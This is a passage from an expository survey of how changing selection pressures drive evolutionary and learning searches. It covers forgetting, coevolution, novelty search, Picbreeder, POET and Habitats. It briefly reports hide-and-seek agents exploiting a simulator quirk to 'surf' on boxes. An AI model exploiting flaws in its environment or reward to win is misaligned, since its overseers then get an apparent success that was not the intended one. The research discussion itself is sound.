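- Keep the old tasks in the score. The collision-avoidance experiment averaged the vehicle's results over all the tests introduced so far. When the third test was added, the average fell only from 1,916 to 1,853, but the score on the first test fell from 2,380 to 1,970. An average can hide a good deal of forgetting.
- Protect the connections that matter for old tasks. In *Reducing catastrophic forgetting when evolving neural networks* (2019), this improved overall performance on four control tasks, but unprotected networks did better on the most recent one.
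- Lock old skills temporarily. *Increasing Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures with the ESP Method* (2015) lets a creature's body change while a new skill evolves, and rejects any body that harms the old skills too much. Afterwards it holds the body fixed while each old skill adapts to it.

Reusing the results of earlier stages makes a schedule look more efficient than it is if one counts only the search time of the final stage. *Incremental Evolution and Development of Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) reports that networks built on layers from earlier tasks beat networks evolved from scratch when both had the same search time on the new task. When the researchers also counted the time spent on the earlier tasks, the two approaches performed about equally.

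### Counting the schedules

Trying every schedule and keeping the best is impractical on one computer, even with a modest number of options. Suppose there are ten candidate stages, the schedule uses four of them in some order, and each can last for one of three durations. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ordered sequences and 3⁴ = 81 ways to assign the durations, which makes 408,240 schedules. Evolution is partly random, so each schedule must be run several times. Twenty runs of each make about 8.2 million runs, which would take about 930 years on one computer if each run took an hour. Varying the world, the lifetime, the encoding or the carry-over rule would require even more runs.

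Twenty repeats may not be enough. If every schedule had exactly a 50 percent chance of success, about eight of the 408,240 would succeed at least 19 times out of 20 by luck. The designer would have to test the apparent winners again.

Foglino, Christakou and Leonetti (2019), in *An Optimization Framework for Task Sequencing in Curriculum Learning*, ran every sequence of practice tasks for some small problems, using agents that learned by reinforcement instead of evolving. In one problem, the agent had to reach a treasure on a grid while avoiding fires and pits. The 12 practice tasks gave 13,345 sequences of up to four tasks, and the researchers ran each one ten times. Without practice tasks, the agent's best policy scored −50, which meant wandering until time ran out. After the best sequence, it scored 19.9.

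They then tested faster ways of searching. Beam search tries every one-task sequence, keeps the best few, extends each by one task, and repeats. It tried only 373 of the 13,345 sequences and found the one that reached a set standard fastest. It did less well at finding the sequence that led to the best final policy, and its choice scored −3. For the 408,240 schedules above, a beam search that kept ten at each step would try 30 + 270 + 240 + 210 = 750 schedules. Running each schedule twenty times would take 15,000 runs instead of 8.2 million.

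The number of schedules isn't a fatal objection by itself, though Seccia, Foglino and colleagues (2022), in *A novel optimization perspective to the problem of designing sequences of tasks*, note that methods based on listing sequences can handle only small problems. The greater difficulty is that beam search needs useful scores for short, unfinished schedules. Foglino and colleagues could get these scores by sending the agent on to the final task, because that task gave measurable results even after poor preparation. If the final task is a broad test of reasoning and every short schedule scores zero, beam search has no basis for choosing which schedules to extend, which is the same needle problem that arose with bit strings.

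### The regress of criteria

Any search over schedules needs a way to score them. Foglino and colleagues used four measures: the agent's initial performance on the final task, the reward it missed while learning, the time it took across the whole schedule to reach a set standard, and the quality of its best policy. Schedules that did well on one measure often did poorly on the others, so a designer has to choose one measure or decide how to combine them.

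A designer needs a single criterion to choose a schedule of fitness functions. Someone who proposes a schedule because they doubt that a single fitness function can guide evolution therefore faces a regress. If the criterion also had to change in stages, the designer would need another one to choose those stages, and so on.

Leaving the fitness function unwritten doesn't avoid the problem. In the worlds that Hahm proposes, creatures reproduce if they manage to, but the designer still has to choose a reproductive plan, the sequence of operations that alters and combines genomes. Plans are usually judged by the population's average fitness, which nobody measures in such a world. Hahm suggests counting the individuals that each plan produces, but concedes that a plan that produces more creatures doesn't necessarily produce more intelligent ones. Hahm also suggests letting the choice of plan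 evolve. Hannun would go further and let the fitness function itself evolve, but expects that researchers would still need some measure of complexity to recognise intelligent behaviour.

A defender of staging can reply that the outer criterion may be much easier to state than the stages needed to meet it. Someone can easily tell whether a robot has fetched a ball without knowing which skills it should learn first. The outer criterion only has to score a schedule's final result, so it doesn't need to reward every useful intermediate step.

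The test that judges a schedule of stages can be far more thorough than an ordinary evaluation, because each run needs it only once. A run with 1,000 candidates and 1,000 generations needs a million ordinary evaluations, so a test that takes as long as 1,000 of them adds only 0.1 percent to the work. It could include long trials on unfamiliar tasks, or human judges. Harvey and colleagues used human judgement in a small way when they chose their first robot by eye, at a point when the official scores were mostly noise.

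The reply stops the regress if somebody can state the outer criterion. But if that criterion rewards only the finished ability, the needle problem remains, and a search over schedules can make only thousands of attempts, while a search over candidates can make billions. The designer therefore needs an outer score that also ranks failures, or enough knowledge to start with schedules that partly work.

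## Competition as a source of changing pressure

Competition can rank programs even when all of them are bad. Random chess programs would all lose to a grandmaster, but if they play each other, every decisive game has a winner, so selection can begin in the first generation. Later generations meet better opponents, because the opponents have been evolving too, so winning takes more skill even though the rule for winning stays the same.

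In coevolution, evolving candidates serve as each other's test. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) explains this by treating the other agents' behaviour as part of each agent's environment. That environment stays the same if only one agent learns, but if the others learn too, the agent's task gets harder every time they learn something useful. leplen had this kind of arms race in mind as an explanation of human intelligence. If an arms race works well enough in a computer, nobody has to invent stages, order them or decide when to switch.

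### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), from OpenAI, is the clearest demonstration. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated playground with walls, boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each time step, every hider gained 1 point if the seekers could see none of the hiders, and lost 1 point if they could see any. The seekers got the opposite. Scoring began after a preparation phase, the first 40 percent of each game, during which the seekers could not move. The only other incentive was a penalty for leaving the play area, so agents earned nothing directly for using boxes or ramps.

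The agents did not evolve. They learned by reinforcement learning, with gradient descent adjusting a neural network that they all shared. Six strategies appeared in turn:

| Strategy | Games played when it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| Hiders lock boxes together into a fort | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get into the fort | About 100 million |
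| Hiders first lock the ramps in place far away | About 110 million |
| Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the ramp defence to be the last strategy to emerge. Riding on boxes worked because of a quirk in the simulator. An agent on top of a box could still push itself along, and if it was holding the box, the box moved with it.

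The experiment produced something much like a schedule that nobody had written, in which most new strategies countered the previous one. The researchers did choose the objects, though, and the details of the world mattered. Fewer strategies appeared when the layout varied less from game to game. Giving each agent its own lock, instead of one that its whole team could open, could greatly increase the number of games needed.

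Baker and colleagues then tested whether the agents had learned anything general. They trained agents with hide-and-seek experience on five new tasks in the same kind of world, and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had previously earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks, two requiring memory and navigation and one that involved moving boxes to marked places. On a counting task, they did slightly worse than the agents trained to explore. The fifth task was to build a shelter around an object, which is close to what the hiders had been doing for hundreds of millions of games. The hide-and-seek agents ended up no better at this than the agents that started from scratch, and learned a little more slowly. These results suggest that an arms race can produce elaborate strategies without much general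 ability. Baker and colleagues think the skills were too entangled with the original game to be easy to reuse.

### Removing the written score

The researchers at OpenAI still decided what counted as winning. Channon (1996), in *The Evolutionary Emergence route to Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the fitness function should be dropped because nobody can specify what intelligence is. Channon and Damper (2000), in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, developed the argument. A written score can select only for what it specifies. Anything beyond that has to come from the organisms' effects on each other, as when one species improves and its competitor must improve or die out. To evolve behaviour that nobody can specify, a programmer should therefore replace the written score with this implicit fitness.

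In *Perpetuating evolutionary emergence*, Channon and Damper support this with a failed attempt by Zaera, Cliff and Bruten to evolve simulated fish that swim in schools. The three researchers concluded that writing a good fitness function can be at least as hard as designing the behaviour by hand. But the explanation they found most convincing was that their simulation was too simple to include the complex interactions that produce real schooling, and removing the fitness function would not have fixed that.

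A score can also select for more than it specifies, as Harvey's robot that could follow a moving target shows. Channon and Damper accept that written scores can produce surprising solutions, but they attribute the surprise to the experimenter's ignorance and don't count it as evolutionary novelty. That makes their claim that a score selects only for what it specifies partly true by definition. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a fixed test stops driving improvement once candidates have mastered it, whereas a rival might continue to drive it.

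### Geb

Channon built a simulated world called Geb to try this out. It is a 20-by-20 grid in which each square has room for one agent. Each agent has a neural network that grows according to the agent's genes and controls five actions: turning left, turning right, moving forward, killing the agent in front and mating with the agent in front. The network takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. There is no food or old age, so agents die only when others kill them or when a newborn takes their square. Channon also left out learning during an agent's lifetime, to rule it out as a cause of the results.

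In the runs described in Channon and Damper's *The Evolutionary Emergence of Socially Intelligent Agents*, simple strategies such as always moving forward and killing did well at first. Then, in every run, the first species to dominate was one whose members turned in tight circles while trying to kill and mate at the same time. Signals from each agent's network stimulated its neighbours, which kept the group turning, and an attacker needed good timing to reach them. Later, "rebels" evolved whose networks picked up these signals, which let them turn to face the circling agents and hold their direction while attacking. No explicit fitness function rewarded either the circling or the response to it. Channon and Damper describe some of these behaviours as "(very) rudimentary social intelligence", and that qualification seems justified.

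After that, the networks became too complicated to interpret, so Channon turned to a statistical test by Bedau and Packard. The test measures how long each gene stays in use, on the assumption that useful genes last. Some genes last by luck, so the test also uses a "shadow" population for comparison. Whenever a real agent dies or two real agents breed, the same happens to shadow agents chosen at random. In *Passing the ALife test*, Channon followed a typical run for 6 million time steps and more than 580 million births. Long-lasting genes built up much faster in the real population than in the shadow, and Geb became the first artificial system to pass the test.

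Channon found that the shadow could drift so far from the real population that comparing them meant little. His paper *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* describes an improved test, in which the shadow restarts as a copy of the real population every 1,000 steps. A gene gains a point if it survives until the next check in the real population but not in the shadow, and loses a point if the reverse happens. For example, if a gene is in use at ten checks in a row and the shadow loses it before four of them, it gains four points. A useless gene is as likely to vanish from one population as from the other, so its expected score is zero.

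Geb passed this version too, although 5 of the 20 runs ended in near-extinction or stagnation. The result is good evidence that evolution kept producing genes that lasted, but not that intelligence grew, because any lasting improvement in killing or mating would raise the statistics in the same way.

### Cycles

Stout and Spector, whom Channon quotes, say that continuing evolution needs a fitness function that always changes but keeps old innovations useful. Competition easily provides the change but doesn't guarantee that old innovations stay useful.

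Suppose each candidate is a team of three fighters, and the stronger fighter always wins. When two teams meet, every fighter on one team fights every fighter on the other, which makes nine fights.

| Team | Strengths | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | Beats B by 5 fights to 4 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | Beats C by 5 fights to 4 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | Beats A by 5 fights to 4 |

A search that starts with A and replaces the champion with any team that beats it can go from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. Every new champion has beaten the last one, so a record of the results looks like steady progress. But each team's strengths add up to 15, and after 300 replacements the champion could be the team the search started with. The yeast that lost to its own ancestors had a similar history.

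One remedy is to keep the old champions and require each new one to beat them all. Once A and C have been champions, the search can no longer accept B, which beats C but loses to A. It has to find a team that beats both, such as one with strengths of 3, 6 and 9, which beats each of A, B and C by 5 fights to 3, with one draw.

### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues at MIT and the company Sakana AI tested this remedy in Core War, a programming game from 1984. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. In Core War, programs called warriors share one computer memory, and the last one running wins. A warrior can write anywhere in the memory, so it can overwrite an opponent's code with an instruction that stops the opponent.

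In a battle between *N* warriors, the score distributes *N* points evenly over time, and the warriors still running at each moment share that moment's points. If two warriors fight and one dies halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. A warrior can therefore raise its score by surviving longer or by killing its opponents sooner.

The search begins with one warrior. In each round, it evolves a new warrior to fight the champions of earlier rounds, then adds the winner to those champions. Instead of using random mutation, the search has a large language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write new warriors and alter existing ones. To preserve variety, it keeps the best warrior of each behavioural type, defined by how many parallel processes the warrior starts and how much memory it covers. When Kumar and colleagues removed this feature, performance fell.

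For comparison, they first ran a separate evolutionary search against each of 294 fixed opponents, all warriors written by people. Warriors that the language model wrote without any evolution beat only 1.7 percent of the human-written ones on average. For 96 percent of the human-written warriors, at least one evolved warrior could win or tie. But the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 28 percent of them, so selection against one fixed opponent had mostly produced specialists.

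They then ran the full method from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that were not used in selection. On average, the champions became more general over the rounds. One champion, which the researchers chose as an example, beat 80 percent of the human-written warriors. Champions from separate runs also became more alike in behavior but not in code. When each new warrior had to compete against as many as ten past champions instead of only the latest, the number of three-way cycles fell by 77 percent.

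This is good evidence that a series of opponents can produce broader skill than a single fixed one, but weaker evidence that the opponents had to change. The main comparison is with a single opponent, and a fixed panel of ten varied human warriors might have worked as well with the same computing. Still, the champions became more general even when each new warrior faced only the latest champion, so a varied panel was not necessary in any single round.

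Keeping old champions to counter cycles also weakens the changing pressure that competition was meant to provide. Kumar and colleagues point out that the fitness function changes less and less as the list of champions grows. If a new warrior already faces 99 of them, adding a hundredth barely changes the test.

### When one side cannot win

Competition ranks candidates only while their results differ. If the hiders found a way to build a fort that no seeker could enter, every seeker would get the lowest score and every hider that built one would get the highest. Selection would then have no basis for improving either side, which researchers call disengagement. The seekers would face the needle problem again, this time because of their opponents' success.

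Hide-and-seek may have come close to this. After the hiders learned to lock the ramps away, the seekers took about 270 million more games to find a counter-strategy. Varying team sizes probably helped to keep the contest going at the end, because one or two hiders often didn't have time to lock all the boxes.

Under implicit fitness, the losing side may disappear. Tierra, a world of self-copying programs that the biologist Thomas Ray built before Geb, produced parasites that had lost almost half of their code and reproduced by running their neighbours' copying instructions. Some hosts became immune, and others evolved code that made a parasite copy the host instead of itself. Channon and Damper note that this could quickly eliminate the parasites, which would also end their pressure on the hosts. In one run of Geb, the only surviving species almost stopped reproducing. When Channon added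 a few agents from other runs, they soon replaced it, so the species had lasted only because it had no rivals.

A score that measures the margin of defeat makes disengagement less likely. In a two-warrior Core War battle, which can last 80,000 time steps, a warrior that dies after 8,000 steps gets 0.1 points and one that dies after 40,000 gets 0.5. Both lose, but selection can still favor the second. Keeping old champions as opponents also helps, since a candidate with no chance against the current champion may still beat an early one.

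### When the world has nothing more to reward

Evenly matched opponents can still run out of useful things to discover. Baker and colleagues think that the hide-and-seek agents are unlikely to get beyond the six strategies unless somebody extends the world. Tierra stopped producing new kinds of behaviour after its early successes. Channon and Damper suggest that these successes were easier than they looked, because of how Tierra's programs located each other's instructions. Changing one binary digit in the original program creates a parasite, and changing another creates a host that resists it.

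Geb has a similar limit, since its agents can combine the five actions in new ways but can't evolve a sixth. Channon's *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* tested whether a larger world would help. Channon measured complexity by the number of different genes used to build an agent's neural network, and varied the world from 10 to 80 squares on each side and the maximum network size from 20 to 160 neurons. Complexity levelled off when only one of these limits increased, but kept rising when both increased together. This rise was only logarithmic, so each doubling of both limits added about the same amount. For example, if each doubling added two genes, adding twenty would take ten doublings, which would make both limits about a thousand times as high.

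Channon concludes that evolving anything as complex as natural organisms in a reasonable time will almost certainly require faster growth than this, and that how to achieve it is an open question. Opponents can replace a hand-written schedule only while the world offers new ways to beat them. One response is to let the environments evolve along with the agents, as the POET system does.

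## Searches that generate their own tasks

POET grew out of a broader argument by three of its designers, the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, that a search for something ambitious often fails because it rewards candidates only for getting closer to the goal. The steps that lead to the goal may look nothing like it, so the search discards them. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which seems to trap them more firmly.

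If they are right, hand-made schedules have the same weakness as goal-only fitness functions, because the designer has to know the stepping stones in advance. Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, argue that dropping the goal doesn't have to mean wandering aimlessly. Researchers call a search without a final goal open-ended, but they disagree about what the word requires:

- The simplest definition, which Lehman and Stanley take from Russell Standish, is that the system keeps producing novel forms. A program that prints random numbers comes close to meeting it.
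- Bedau and Packard, whose statistical test Geb passed, look for a continuing supply of adaptive traits. Better ways of killing neighbours would qualify.
- Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, describe a search that branches out and collects interesting discoveries along the way. This is closest to what people usually want, but somebody has to judge what is interesting.

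### Novelty search

Novelty search takes the simplest definition and turns it into an algorithm. The programmer first decides how to describe a candidate's behaviour, for example by where a robot ends up. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Run each candidate and record its behaviour.
2. Find the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from them.
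3. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
4. Breed from the candidates with the highest novelty.

Suppose *k* is 3 and the distance measure is the squared distance between final positions. A robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 metres from its three nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. One that stops 10, 11 and 12 metres away scores about 122, even if it is further from the goal.

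Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in two mazes. Each robot had a neural network that sensed nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The networks evolved through NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. For comparison, they ran NEAT with a score based on the straight-line distance between the robot's final position and the goal, and again with random scores. The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, and the route to the goal first led away from it.

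| Selection for | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | – |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random. In the medium maze, it took about three times as many evaluations as novelty search, an average of 56,334 compared with 18,274.

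The goal-based score failed because it measured distance to the goal in a straight line, ignoring the walls. A score that measured distance along the corridors would have improved all the way to the goal, and ordinary selection would probably have done well with it. But writing that score requires a map of the maze, and nobody knows the equivalent route to general intelligence. The experiment is good evidence against using resemblance to the goal to measure progress when the route is unknown, but weaker evidence against goals in general.

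Novelty search also needs some knowledge from the designer, who must choose how to describe behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, so that robots in opposite corners could count as identical, the search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. But recording the robot's position 200 times per run instead of once did no significant harm, although it made the space of possible behaviours enormous.

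The last column of the table illustrates the usual objection that searching for novelty alone is aimless in large spaces. With two outer walls gone, a robot could keep producing new behavior by stopping somewhere different in the empty area outside, without learning anything about mazes. Lehman and Stanley answer that the goal-based search did no better there. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone who has to search a large space. When the maze was enclosed, the easiest way to reach a new place was to get better at steering through corridors, so the walls partly served the purpose of a fitness function.

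Novelty search uses the same rule throughout a run, but the selection pressure keeps changing because a behaviour that was new in one generation is in the archive by the next. A single fitness function can therefore produce something like a schedule if its score depends on the history of the run.

### MAP-Elites

Novelty search doesn't reward improvements to a behaviour it has already found. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune described in 2015, does reward them. The programmer divides the possible behaviours into a grid. For walking robots, one axis might be height and the other the share of time that a foot touches the ground. Each cell stores the best robot found so far with that combination. The algorithm picks a stored robot, mutates it, tests the result and works out which cell it belongs to. It stores the new robot there if the cell is empty or if the new robot outscores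 the one already there.

A mutated copy of a tall robot can thus be the best short robot, and its descendants may later return to the tall cells with an improvement that mutating only tall robots would not have produced. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a related system, the Innovation Engine, that evolved pictures and kept the best one for each category in an image-recognition network. The ancestors of a good picture had often been the best in seemingly unrelated categories. The designer of such a system still chooses the categories and the score, but doesn't have to guess which categories will lead to improvements in others.

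### Picbreeder

Much of the case against goals comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures from 2008 until about 2016. Each picture was drawn by a small neural network that took a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and output its brightness and sometimes its colour. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents, from which NEAT produced the next 15. They could also publish a picture for anyone else to continue breeding from.

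Users found recognisable skulls, butterflies, cars and dolphins in this way, although nearly all such networks draw shapeless blobs. The skull's ancestors included pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces one car back through a frog and an eye to a face.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to evolve six of these pictures again. They used the site's software but replaced the users with a fitness function that measured similarity to the target picture. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 networks per generation.

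| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in those runs | Connections, original and re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 and 23 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 and 26 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 and 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 |

Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of similarity would have made matters worse, because the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye and would have scored even lower.

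The comparison is biased in Picbreeder's favor in one respect. Its users did not set out to make that skull, and Woolley and Stanley chose it as a target because somebody had already found it. The figure of 74 generations covers only the successful lineage and leaves out everyone who found nothing. A fairer count would include the whole site. Earle and colleagues have the ancestry of 9,758 published pictures, and a typical session lasted slightly more than 20 generations. At 15 pictures per generation, that is roughly 3 million pictures, not counting sessions that people abandoned. Even on this count, the users did very well, because they produced thousands of published pictures from fewer candidates than the 4.5 million tested in a single failed search for the skull.

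Users did not get a particular picture on request, though. Woolley and Stanley say that evolving the skull again from scratch would be virtually impossible even for a person, and that users who arrived with a specific picture in mind often found the site frustrating. They suggest judging such a search by whether it keeps producing interesting things. Not being able to choose the result is a serious limitation for someone who wants one particular thing, such as general intelligence. It would matter less if many different designs would count as generally intelligent, just as many different pictures count as a face.

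Picbreeder also used people as its fitness function. They recognised promising shapes before those shapes resembled anything in particular, and they changed their minds when something better turned up. A search for general intelligence that needs a generally intelligent selector is useful to engineers, but it doesn't explain how to start without general intelligence.

### How the skull network works inside

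Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to copy the skull. They rearranged the evolved network into regular layers, gave the connections new random strengths and trained them to reproduce the picture. The result looked identical to the original, though training failed without the rearrangement. Aiming directly at this target can therefore work with a different search method. They object to what the training produced inside the network.

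The network's only inputs are positions in the picture, so researchers can view every neuron's output as a picture too. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons formed a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appeared only in the final output. Kumar and colleagues then varied one connection at a time. In the evolved network, varying one connection opened and closed the skull's mouth, and varying another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every connection they varied distorted the picture in a meaningless way.

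Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, separately in several places, and entangled because features that should vary independently affect each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They think that fractured entangled representations, if common in large AI models, may limit how well the models generalise, create and continue to learn.

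They explain this by the order in which features develop. In the lineage that led to the skull, symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, well before anything like a face, and later changes built on it. Language models, by contrast, are trained on arithmetic and calculus together, and may develop separate makeshift arithmetic for calculus before they have learned arithmetic properly. If this is right, it supports the claim that selection pressures must change over time, since a fixed target would produce the right behaviour with the wrong internal structure. But Kumar and colleagues doubt that anyone could write out the right order by hand, which would mean deciding, for example, whether a model should learn about toasters before ovens.

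Kumar and colleagues wrote a position paper about a toy problem. It compares only a few pictures in detail, and the two kinds of network differed in several ways. One grew gradually from a very small network under human selection, while the other had its full size from the start. Kumar and colleagues say that the importance of NEAT is not well understood, although the bloated networks in Woolley and Stanley's runs suggest that pursuing a goal does damage even with NEAT. Their evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3, for example, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made that mistake, but its answers alone don't show whether it had learned a single way of doing arithmetic or had just seen more examples.

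A later experiment gives the idea some practical support. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built a network by hand to compute the absolute value of a number, whose graph is a symmetrical V. One connection set the slope of both sides. They repeatedly trained it toward a different slope and back, using only positive numbers, and then tested it on negative numbers. Networks that had learned the V by ordinary training forgot the negative side much more than the hand-built ones. Evolved picture networks had a similar advantage over trained copies.

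Forgetting is one of the main problems in staged evolution, and a population with well-organised networks might need less freezing and retesting between stages. But new training that breaks the symmetry, or requires too large a change in slope at once, destroys the organisation and brings the forgetting back.

### POET

Picbreeder's users invented new aims as they went along. POET, from Uber AI Labs, automates this for a two-legged robot in a flat, two-dimensional world. Each robot has its own obstacle course, and the courses change along with the robots:

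1. **Create.** The algorithm alters existing courses to make new ones. Courses start as flat ground and can acquire gaps, stumps and rough terrain.
2. **Filter.** It keeps a new course only if the current robots seem likely to make progress on it with some training. A course that is far too hard would give every robot the same hopeless score.
3. **Optimise.** It trains a separate neural network for each course, using evolution strategies.
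4. **Transfer.** From time to time it tries networks from some courses on others. If a visiting network does better than the local one, it takes over.

POET's filter improves on an earlier system called minimal criterion coevolution, in which mazes and maze-solving robots evolved together. A maze survived if at least one robot could solve it, and a robot survived if it could solve at least one maze. The system didn't reward a robot for solving a maze well. It also threw out any maze that was slightly too hard for the current robots, even if one of them could soon have learned to solve it. POET keeps problems that are just out of reach and trains on them.

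Wang and colleagues took difficult courses that POET had invented and solved, and tried to solve them in other ways. Training networks directly on these courses failed, and so did starting with easy courses and gradually building up to the difficult ones. Transferring networks between courses was essential to POET's success, which fits the idea that useful practice often comes from unexpected tasks.

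The gradual method was an algorithm that took a direct path to the target course, so its failure doesn't prove that a good hand-made schedule would fail. Choosing the courses from among POET's own successes also favours POET, just as choosing the skull favoured Picbreeder. Neither comparison tests training on every course in a fixed, varied set from the start. Such a test could separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of changing the tasks over time.

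POET also trains a specialist for each course, so it can produce a population that collectively handles many kinds of terrain even though no single member does. If the aim is general intelligence, the designer has to add a reward for breadth.

### AI-generating algorithms

In the same year, Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, placed POET in a much larger research programme. Most AI researchers, in Clune's account, follow a "manual" path. They invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, such as kinds of memory or attention, and assume that someone will eventually combine dozens of them into a working machine. An AI-generating algorithm would instead learn as much as possible of the design by itself. It would need to do three things:

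- find network architectures
- find the learning algorithms that train them
- generate the environments in which they learn

Clune considered generating environments the hardest and least studied of these, and saw POET as an early attempt at it. He was optimistic partly because of the history of computer vision, where people first programmed the whole system, then only the visual features, and from about 2012 let networks learn everything. He thought the self-generating path was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, but he was highly uncertain.

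Clune also calls it "the only approach that we are certain can work", because Darwinian evolution has already produced human minds. This repeats the argument from evolutionary algorithms, and the certainty applies only to evolution on the scale of the Earth. Clune acknowledges that nobody knows which parts of that process can be left out to make it feasible to run.

Since 2019, researchers have made progress on the separate parts. *Enhanced POET* (2020) says that the original version still struggled to balance creativity and optimisation. More recently, researchers have used language models to do much of the inventing. In ADAS, for instance, one AI agent writes the code for others, and OMNI-EPIC, which Clune co-designed, writes new training environments as programs. But according to Kumar and colleagues, as of 2025 there was still no established way to combine an open-ended search with the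 training of large models. Today's strongest systems don't fit either path neatly, because people designed their architectures and training methods, and gradient descent then trained them on a great deal of data.

### Habitats

POET changes the world and leaves the robot's basic task, walking, the same. Habitats, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind described in November 2026, keeps the world fixed and evolves the reward functions. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, pair each reward function with a policy that has trained on it. They then test every policy under every reward function, which gives a table they call the cross-fitness matrix. With three pairs, it might look like this:

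| | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | **9** | 2 | 7 |
| Policy B | 1 | **8** | 3 |
| Policy C | 4 | 3 | **6** |
| Random actions | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A pair survives if its policy gets the highest score under the pair's own reward and also beats random actions. Pairs A and B survive, but pair C doesn't, because policy A scores 7 under reward C and policy C scores only 6. The rule removes rewards that are impossible to learn, since no policy beats random actions under them. It also removes many rewards that restate another one in different code.

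A language model called the Planner then uses the matrix to choose how many new rewards to create, which survivors to use as parents and what to try next. Its instructions are to propose something radical if the policies have become too similar. A second language model, the Mutator, writes the new reward functions as code.

Bolouri and colleagues tested Habitats on a card-handling game and three simulated bodies: a cart balancing a pole, a one-legged hopper and a running "cheetah". The rewards it produced led to a smooth backward gallop, a low crawl and card games based on prime numbers. They measured diversity by comparing the rows of the matrix, on a scale from 0 if all policies have the same pattern of strengths to 1 if the patterns don't overlap. The final populations averaged 0.38, compared with 0.22 without the Planner and 0.16 when the language model wrote each reward without seeing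 any parents. The policies were about as good at their own rewards with the Planner as without it.

Each method's diversity score depends on the rewards that method generated, so the comparison is a little circular. A separate test avoids this problem. The researchers chose ten new card tasks in advance, froze 15 policies from each method, and trained a controller to switch between them. After 10,000 practice episodes, the controller using the Habitats policies won about 62 percent of its comparisons with policies trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 episodes. The controller using policies from the version without the Planner won about 53 percent. These figures exclude the training needed to evolve the policies, which is worthwhile only if people reuse the policies often enough.

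The tests were small, with four simple environments, three runs of each, and 6 to 15 generations in the main experiments. Still, Habitats is a direct counterexample to the idea that a designer must write a series of fitness functions by hand. The designer wrote one survival rule, and the fitness functions evolved under it. But that rule doesn't favour intelligence. In one card run, a policy good at several existing tasks wiped out a number of specialists, and the Planner responded by creating new niches for specialists.

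### Levelling off

Lehman and Stanley noted in 2011 that innovation in PolyWorld, a simulated world of competing creatures, eventually slowed, as it had in Tierra. Searches that generate their own tasks postpone this slowdown, but each works within a space of tasks that a person defined. POET's courses contain gaps, stumps and rough ground, so a robot will never have to open a locked door. Bolouri and colleagues extended some runs of Habitats to as many as 30 generations and found that it stayed more diverse than the alternatives, but they say they cannot claim unlimited evolution because its environments are bounded.

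One way to enlarge the space of tasks is to write them in code, as OMNI-EPIC does. Code can express far more tasks than a list of obstacles can, including endless pointless ones, such as pressing a button 417 times and then 418 times. A filter for difficulty won't remove these, because a robot can learn them with a reasonable amount of practice. The larger the space, the more the search depends on judging which tasks are interesting.

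### Language models as judges of interest

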